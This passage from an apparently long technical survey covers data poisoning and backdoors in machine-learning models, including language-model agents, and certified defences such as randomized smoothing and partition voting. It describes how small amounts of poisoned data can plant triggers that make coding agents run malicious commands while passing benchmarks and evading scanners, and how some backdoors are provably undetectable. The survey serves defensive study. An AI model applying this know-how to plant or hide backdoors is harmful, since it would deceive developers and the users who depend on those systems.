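These rates are for 32 tries. By the formula for repeated attempts, 92.7% corresponds to an average of at least about 8% for a single try, and 10.5% to at least about 0.35%. Many users will encounter an ordinary folder name many times, so the rate over repeated tries is more relevant for a deployed agent.

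Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of runs. Immediately after pretraining, even the correct trigger rarely worked, because the model had not yet learned the format of user requests. A developer who ran a poisoning trial only at that point could have concluded that the attack had failed. With the ordinary folder name, the attack's success rate in the largest model rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage and was 91.3% and 92.7% after the next two.

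With only 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the training data, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. That result is very uncertain because it comes from a single run, and at the 0.1% rate one run gave 20.0% while the average of three was 10.5%. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably affected every model in the gibberish trials. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour to be planted and on the training that follows.

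The two studies' findings on model size are compatible because they varied different things. Souly and colleagues increased the model size and the amount of clean text together, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed to pass a threshold stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, and so the same amount of poison, about 100 million tokens. They found that the attack's success rate after further training rose steeply with model size. Both results fit the view that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, and that a larger model may retain more from the same amount. The gibberish trials were also poorly suited to showing such a difference in retention, because with 250 documents every model was already far above the threshold.

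Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The largest model they tested is small by current standards, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% is a reason to test bigger models but can't be used to predict how those models will perform.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

In both studies a large amount of clean text failed to dilute the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made it stronger. (The title refers to the claim in homeopathy that dilution strengthens a remedy.)

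Their simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then read 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

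In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with the shape of a digit from 0 to 4, so either could explain the label 7. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shapes, leaving the patch as the explanation.

Language models showed the same effect. The team fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written all the lists for a user with one particular name. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. In a third experiment, which used examples of cheating on tasks, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the team mixed in clean examples.

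Clarke and colleagues propose a simple model of the number lists. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$ (from 0 to 1) measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set them at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it is about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated ($q=0$), $L$ stays at 0.03 however many there are. This matches another experiment, in which replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to zero.

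A tester who fine-tunes a trial model on one supplier's data alone could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful once the developer mixes it with similar data from elsewhere. The trial has to use the same mixture as the real model. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two small language models and one digit network, so how far this applies to large models is unknown.

### Scanning the trained model

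Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The main technique for scanning a model, trigger inversion, searches for inputs that make the model produce a suspicious output, much as a gradient attack searches for a harmful change to an image.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, measured how well this search works as triggers become more complicated. Each planted backdoor activated only if a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko used an existing scanner, Piccolo, to find likely strings, and used the backdoored model's reactions to train a second model to recognise the trigger rule. For sets of one or two strings, this worked as well as having correctly labelled examples. For three to eight strings,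 it needed more examples. With 10,000 examples, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy at nine strings, and most failed to at ten.

The scanner searched for inputs that would produce one fixed sentence, which Kaneko had chosen as the planted response. A tester examining an unfamiliar model often doesn't know the planted response, which could be gibberish, insecure code or a leaked file. If a scan finds a short string that reliably makes an agent run a stranger's program, the tester has strong evidence of a backdoor. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and weaker still if the tester had to guess which behaviour to look for.

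Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors without finding the trigger. They tested activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal signals while it runs, on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. An adjustment built from six general questions, without the trigger, worked no better than a random one. An adjustment built from the trigger worked better, but someone who already knows the trigger needs it much less.

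A scan can also miss a backdoor because of the hardware it runs on. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) demonstrated a backdoor that depends on tiny differences in how computer chips round numbers. A model with such a backdoor can behave well on an auditor's machine but badly on the one that serves customers. The tester should therefore scan the model on the hardware that will run it.

### Further clean training

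More training on clean data might erase a backdoor that a developer can't find, but the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The attack had worked almost perfectly in every case at the start, but how fast it weakened depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through the earlier training. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the folder-name backdoor was almost unchanged after three stages of clean training.

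Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, although the work of Hu and colleagues might suggest the opposite. Graf's team planted a preference for one company over a competitor, using poison that made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

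One plausible reason for the difference is that this preference had no trigger and affected answers to ordinary questions, which clean training can change directly. A backdoor depends on a trigger that may never occur in the clean data, so training on that data may do little to remove it. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also differ in model size, later training and measure. A developer can test whether clean training removes a planted behaviour by including that training in a poisoning trial, but the result will apply only to that kind of behaviour.

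Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, so they should also watch what an agent does. The system around the agent can restrict its access to files and networks, and ask a person to approve risky commands. These controls work even if no one knows the trigger, because the attack eventually has to produce an action. They are less useful if the planted behaviour is a biased answer or a subtle flaw in a program, which no rule about commands would catch.

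### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners could fix some of these failures, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that runs in a reasonable time.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model, but has built it so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, gets the loan approved. The company can then sell applicants the changes they need to make.

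The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the classifier's normal answer. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This hides the backdoor from a black-box tester, but someone who reads the model's code might notice the checker.

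The second construction hides the backdoor even from a white-box tester. It applies to a simple network that classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

The training procedure draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer changes only the distribution of the $g_i$, giving it a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts the value $z$ inside each term's cosine, $\cos(2\pi z)$, by about one half. Because $\cos(2\pi(z+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi z)$, each term changes sign, and so does the answer. To anyone without the key, the $g_i$ look as if they were drawn honestly.

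This also limits what robustness tests can establish. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could plant such a backdoor in it, no efficient test could distinguish the resulting classifier from a robust one, even though every input would have an adversarial example.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The team proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same answers but whose gradient is zero for every measure of error. Training the new network by gradient descent doesn't change it, so any backdoor remains.

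Some defences do not require detection. The bank could demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, if the bank supplies the random numbers or can verify them. It could also add random noise to each application and average the model's outputs, which neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. Partition-based certificates and differential privacy also limit the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them.

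The signature construction requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second construction requires that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no fast solution. A version for another simple network relies instead on the difficulty of sparse PCA. A fast algorithm for one of these problems would invalidate the result that depends on its difficulty. The proofs also require that the tester has limited computing time and that the attacker trains the model or controls the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger, white-box result only for networks with a single hidden layer and random features, not for the deep networks that developers now train.

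An attacker who can only contribute data has less power. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoning alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor in their sense, and Kaneko later proved a related result. If an attacker plants a trigger rule solely through the labels on $m$ training examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, because the finished model distinguishes triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

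Kaneko's experiments with four language models are consistent with this. When the secret rule concerned one position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models applied it to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret number for every position, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than guessing.

The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. It also assumes the defender has access to the weights and a representative set of triggers, perhaps from an earlier attack. A tester examining an unfamiliar model usually has no triggers.

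## Guarantees that can be proved

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction.

Drews and colleagues produce such proofs for decision trees. Their program computes the range each count must lie in and checks that the prediction stays the same throughout, which avoids retraining the tree on every possible training set. On a dataset of about 13,000 images of 1s and 7s, the program took 90 seconds to prove that a tree would classify one image as a 7 even if an attacker had supplied up to 192 of the training images. Checking this by retraining would require training about $10^{432}$ trees. The ranges can be wider than necessary, so the program sometimes fails to certify a safe prediction, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

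Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and has a certificate for. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. If a model has 45% certified accuracy and 60% accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

Most certificates prove only that an attacker cannot change a prediction, not that the prediction is correct. A fraud detector that approves every payment would qualify, because its output never changes. A certificate that the prediction is correct is more useful, but it requires an assumption about the rule that determines the correct labels, because data that may be poisoned cannot establish that rule on its own.

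### Randomized smoothing

For a linear classifier, a certificate against altered inputs takes one line of arithmetic. The two-feature classifier $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ gives the input (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.5. The L2 distance from that input to the boundary is $0.5/\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx0.139$, so no smaller change can alter the answer. Large neural networks have no such formula. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by certifying a vote over many noisy copies of the input instead of the network itself. The method works as follows:

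1. Train a network, called the base classifier, on images with random noise added to every brightness value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. To classify a new image, make many noisy copies of it and run each one through the base classifier.
3. Return the class that wins the most votes. The network and the vote together are the smoothed classifier.
4. From the vote count, calculate a number $p$ such that the base classifier almost certainly gives the winning class to at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies.
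5. If $p$ is above one half, certify the answer against every change whose L2 size is below $R$.

With two classes, the radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p=0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the certified radius is about 0.64. The same formula is safe with more classes if the tester treats all the losing classes as a single rival.

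The proof considers what happens when an attacker changes the image by $\delta$. All the noisy copies then shift by $\delta$ too. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. The worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share of votes for the original class falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

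In the example, a change of size 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst. A change of size 0.64 could lower it to 50%, and the class could lose its majority. The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier's design, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p$ alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius. For the linear classifier above, the formula gives exactly 0.139.

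Certification is slow mainly because it needs many noisy copies of each input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, because a finite sample can't show that $p$ is exactly 1.

Classifying an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, classification took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause the system to abstain by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to even. Abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but it may still suit someone who wants to disrupt the system.

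The table gives results for ImageNet.

| Certified L2 radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Even the largest radius here is too small to cover the attacks in the usual ImageNet test, which RobustBench uses for its scores. In that test, an attacker can change each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 4/255. Changing them all by that amount gives a change of L2 size 6.1, about twice the radius in the last row.

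### Splitting the training data and voting

Voting can also give a certificate against poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into separate parts, train one model on each, and return the answer that most models give. They assign each example to a part using a hash of its content alone, so adding or removing one example leaves the others in place and changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random numbers in advance.

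Suppose 34 of 50 models label a picture "cat" and 16 label it "dog". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the margin of 18 by two. After nine such changes the vote is tied at 25, so the prediction withstands nine poisoned examples if ties go to "cat" and eight if they go to "dog". An altered example counts as two changes, so the prediction withstands only four of them in either case.

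The number of models limits how many poisoned examples the vote can withstand. In the poisoning trials described earlier, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Withstanding that many requires a margin of about 500 votes, so the developer has to train at least 500 or so separate models, and with only that many, all of them would have to agree.

Using more models also leaves less training data for each. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on 60,000 handwritten digits and on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

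| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |

A model can learn to read digits from very few examples, so splitting the data does little harm on that task. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 made the certificates smaller, because the weaker models disagreed more often. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on fewer than half the images even without an attack.

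*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, splitting the training set, training the most data-efficient learner on each part and having the resulting models vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Refinements such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which reuses each example in several models, could then improve the certificates only by a constant factor.

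The method does better against an attacker who can only change labels, because every model can then learn general visual features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, with a clean accuracy of 89%.

These certificates assume that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model, which is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker must change to flip each model's vote, then find the smallest total that changes the ensemble's prediction. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, and flipping any of the seven takes 20 changed labels. The ordinary certificate guarantees the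 prediction against only one or two changed labels, depending on how ties are broken. But the attacker must flip two or three models, which takes 40 or 60 changed labels, so the prediction withstands 39 or 59.

With this method, ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models with the ordinary certificate, comparing medians over the test set. This weakens the case for training huge numbers of models, but the comparison covers only changed labels. The exact calculation applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues rely on looser bounds for networks of ordinary width.

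Voting can also help against backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this requires the additional assumption that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. If a yellow sticker alone makes clean models misread a stop sign, a proof that poisoned data would not change their vote does not prevent the misreading.

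The developer also has to know how much poison to expect. The gang in the earlier bank example could make 12,000 poisoned payments from 200 accounts. If the bank splits its data by payment, it needs a margin of about 24,000 votes. If it keeps all of an account's payments in the same part, each account can affect only one model, and a margin of about 400 is enough. But the gang's shop has only 3,000 genuine payments, so each of 400 models would be trained on seven or eight of them on average, which is probably too few to learn what fraud at that shop looks like.

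A developer who can't realistically assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples can split the data by date. Wang and Feizi regularly train a new model on recent data and let the latest models vote. If they train one each month on the last two months of data, a three-month attack can affect at most four models, however many examples the attacker adds. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same if its lead is too large for four changed votes to overturn.

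### Predictions guaranteed to be correct

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, define a learner (a training algorithm together with the predictions it produces) that combines reliability and robustness. For each input, a robustly-reliable learner either abstains or gives a label and the amount of poisoning it tolerates. The label is guaranteed to be correct on two conditions:

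- The true rule belongs to a class of rules that the developer chose in advance.
- The attacker has corrupted no more of the training data than the stated amount.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker designed all the poisoned data to target that one input. A model that always answers "negative" can receive an ordinary certificate against any amount of poisoning, but it isn't robustly reliable unless "always negative" is the only rule in the class.

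For each of the two possible labels, the learner finds the rule that gives the input that label while making the fewest mistakes on the training data. It predicts the label whose rule makes fewer mistakes, and abstains if the counts are equal. The prediction's tolerance, meaning the number of corrupted training examples it can withstand, is the larger count minus one. This works because the true rule can disagree only with poisoned examples. If every rule that labels the input positive makes at least three mistakes, and the attacker corrupted at most two examples, none of those rules can be the true one.

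Take a line with negative examples at 1, 2 and 3 and positive examples at 7, 8 and 9. The developer assumes the true rule is a threshold, with everything below it negative and everything above it positive.

| Input | Fewest mistakes if negative | Fewest mistakes if positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Negative, safe against 2 poisoned examples |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | Negative, safe against none |
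| 5 | 0 | 0 | Abstains |

For the point 0.5 to be positive, the threshold would have to lie below it, so all three negative examples would have to be poisoned. For 2.5 to be positive, only the example at 3 would have to be poisoned. Either label for 5 fits the data perfectly, so the learner can't guarantee a label there even if none of the examples are poisoned.

An attacker can still make the learner less useful. Suppose the true threshold is 5 and the attacker adds positive examples at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Labelling 0.5 negative now requires three mistakes, the same as labelling it positive, so the learner abstains. With two of these examples, it would have answered "negative" and stated a tolerance of two. With four, it would answer "positive" and state a tolerance of three. That answer is wrong, but it doesn't break the guarantee because the attacker added more examples than the stated tolerance.

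Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with this guarantee can be confident on more inputs. If two rules disagree about an input and differ on few enough training examples, an attacker can relabel half of those examples so that both rules fit the data equally well and nobody can tell which is true.

How often the learner abstains depends on the number of features. For rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary, and data spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the share of inputs with a guarantee is at least

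$$1-\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta+\epsilon),$$

where $\eta$ is the poisoned share and $\epsilon$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. With nine features, 1% poison and a sampling error of 0.1%, the learner is confident on over 80% of inputs. With 100 features the formula guarantees only 34%, and with the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture it guarantees nothing, although the true share could be higher. The general method also has to search for the best rule again for each new input, which amounts to retraining the model every time someone uses it.

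Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, extended the idea to test-time attacks. The learner now reports a reliability radius with each label, and the label is correct as long as the attacker moved the input by less than that distance. In the example with clean data, every threshold that fits the data lies between 3 and 7, so they all give inputs below 3 the same label. An input that arrives at 0.5 therefore has a radius of 2.5, and one that arrives at 2.5 has a radius of 0.5.

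The 2023 paper also has a version for data that no rule in the class fits perfectly, and this version can allow for some poisoning. If one of the six examples may be poisoned, the threshold could lie anywhere from 2 to 8, and the radius at 0.5 falls to 1.5. The paper leaves open how to do these calculations efficiently for neural networks.

### Models that can fit anything

Neural networks raise a more basic difficulty than computing time. Suppose the developer in the example drops the threshold assumption and allows any rule. One rule labels everything below 5 negative and everything above it positive. Another does the same except in a tiny interval around 0.5, which it labels positive. Both fit all six examples, so the learner has to abstain at 0.5. The same reasoning applies to every other new input, so the guarantee is still true but covers no predictions.

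In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2025, revised from a 2024 paper) fix the definition by measuring how complicated each rule is. The user states a poisoning budget, and the learner returns a label with two complexity values, $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$. $c_{\text{low}}$ is the complexity of a rule that gives this label and makes no more mistakes than the budget allows. Every rule that gives a different label within the budget has a complexity of at least $c_{\text{high}}$. The label is therefore correct if the true rule is simpler than $c_{\text{high}}$ and the attacker stayed within the budget. If $c_{\text{high}}$ is no greater than $c_{\text{low}}$, the learner abstains.

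On a line, one measure of a rule's complexity is how often it switches between negative and positive. With no poisoning, a rule that labels 0.5 negative needs one switch, and a rule that labels it positive needs two. The answer "negative" is therefore guaranteed if the true rule switches fewer than two times. The result is the same with a budget of one or two poisoned examples. With a budget of three, the rules "always negative" and "always positive" both become possible, and neither needs a switch, so the learner abstains. With a limit of one switch, the learner thus again tolerates two poisoned examples, as it did under the threshold assumption.

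Under another measure, which suits data with any number of features, a rule is more natural when its boundary lies further from the input. To rule out a label with a budget of $b$ poisoned examples, the learner needs only the distance to the $(b+1)$-th nearest example with a different label. For an input at 0.5 and a budget of two, the third-nearest negative example is at 3, a distance of 2.5. The answer "negative" is correct if the true boundary is more than 2.5 away. If 0.5 were positive, the points at 1, 2 and 3 would be positive too, so all three examples would have to be poisoned, which exceeds the budget. This calculation requires no retraining and works with several classes.

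Blum and Saless found fast methods for several such measures, but concede that computing the guarantees can take a great deal of computation in general. For one measure, which is based on the distance from the boundary to all the examples together, the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes. The user also has to decide how complicated the true rule might be, which can't be determined from the data. A doctor or engineer may know enough to set a limit when the rule is a threshold on one measurement, but it is hard to say how close the true boundary between "cat" and "dog" comes to a given photograph.

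### Certified systems in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy for altered images still falls quickly as the radius grows. *CEAR* (2026) combines several smoothed networks. In one set of its tests on small images, with $\sigma=1$, certified accuracy was 30% at a radius of 0.5 and 8% at a radius of 2.0.

Certificates against poisoning now exist for language models of modest size. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy learned from its own 100 of the 50,000 training examples, and the copies then voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. That is close to 250, the most that a vote among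 500 models can certify.

The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, so a certified call can still be wrong. The model without this training chose the right tool 40% of the time. Training and setting up all the copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel on enough processors would cut the time back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

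Longer texts are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it, so a poisoned example that changes the first token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between proving that no token will change and proving that the model will not produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token and give A 10 votes, B 8 and a harmful token 2. Moving one vote from A to B produces a tie and moving two puts B ahead, but an attacker has to move six votes to put the harmful token ahead of both.

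Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies each of three models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on people's preferences between answers. The simplest vote guaranteed that about the first six tokens would not change with one poisoned example, but it guaranteed less than one token on average with nine. Ruling out a particular harmful answer was easier, and those guarantees covered 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples.

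The vote also helped against an attack too large for any of these certificates to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which was enough to reach all 20 parts, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

These certificates apply only to the fine-tuning data. The copies all start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in its web text could be in every copy, and the vote would not remove it. To certify pretraining against 250 poisoned documents in the same way, a developer would have to pretrain at least about 500 language models, each on 0.2% of the text.

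## Weighing robustness against accuracy, usefulness and speed

Pretraining hundreds of separate language models to get a certificate is an extreme case, but milder defences can still make a system less accurate, slower, or more likely to refuse harmless requests. The developer has to decide whether the protection is worth these drawbacks. For classifiers, the main drawback is lower accuracy on clean inputs, and theorists disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

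### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean just above 0 if the label is +1, or just below 0 if it is −1.

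Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging the features cancels most of the random variation, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A developer who wants the highest clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average and mostly ignore the strong feature.

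An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of an input with the opposite label, and their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, which is always close to 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error on this task is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

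$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, the fraction $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the strong feature alone.

The limit follows from a count over 10,000 inputs. In ordinary data, the strong feature is wrong on 500 of them, and on those it disagrees with the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of these 500 disagreements, or 20%. After the attack, the features disagree on the 9,500 inputs where the strong feature is right. These inputs look just like the earlier disagreements, so the classifier again follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right. On the other 500 inputs, the strong and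 weak features now all point to the wrong label. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the change, the weak features are typical of the opposite label, and someone who knew exactly how the data was generated would guess that label too. Whether the attacker has fooled the classifier or changed the correct label depends on what determines that label. A spam message padded with words from the news is still spam, because the sender's purpose has not changed. But if someone edits a photograph of a cat until everybody sees a dog, the correct label is "dog". The example is therefore a better model of spam or fraud than of photographs.

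### Are real image classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest L-infinity distance between two training pictures with different labels in each of four datasets. An attacker who can change each brightness value by up to $\epsilon$ can make two pictures identical only if they are no more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

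| Dataset | Attack limit $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The last two rows exclude a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. For house numbers, they exclude three pictures out of 73,257.

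If all pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than $r$. It gives each picture the label of the nearest class. A cat picture that an attacker has moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from everything else. Yang and colleagues conclude that image classification involves no built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness. The data in the example by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because normal distributions overlap. Their theorem also applies only if the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class means.

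This proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it. The classifier depends on every possible picture of a cat, but a developer has only some of them, and a new picture of a cat may be closer to a dog picture in the training set than to any of the cat pictures. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only collected pictures, and that curated benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

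One set of experiments suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from poor generalisation, meaning that what a network learns from its training pictures does not carry over to new ones. An adversarially trained network withstood a 10-step PGD attack on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 99.8% on the training set to 83.5% on the test set, while a standard network's fell only from 100% to 93.8%.

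Dropout, a common remedy for poor generalisation, switches off random parts of a network during training. On images of house numbers, it raised one robust network's accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. A standard network with dropout was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.7%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and dropout did not make networks trained with plain adversarial training more robust.

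### Why correct examples can increase the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how robustness and accuracy can conflict when data is scarce, even if a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists. In a simple case with three features, the true rule is $y=2x_1+0x_2+5x_3$ and the training set has one example, (0, 0, 1), with the answer 5. Many rules fit this example, and the training method chooses the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 5).

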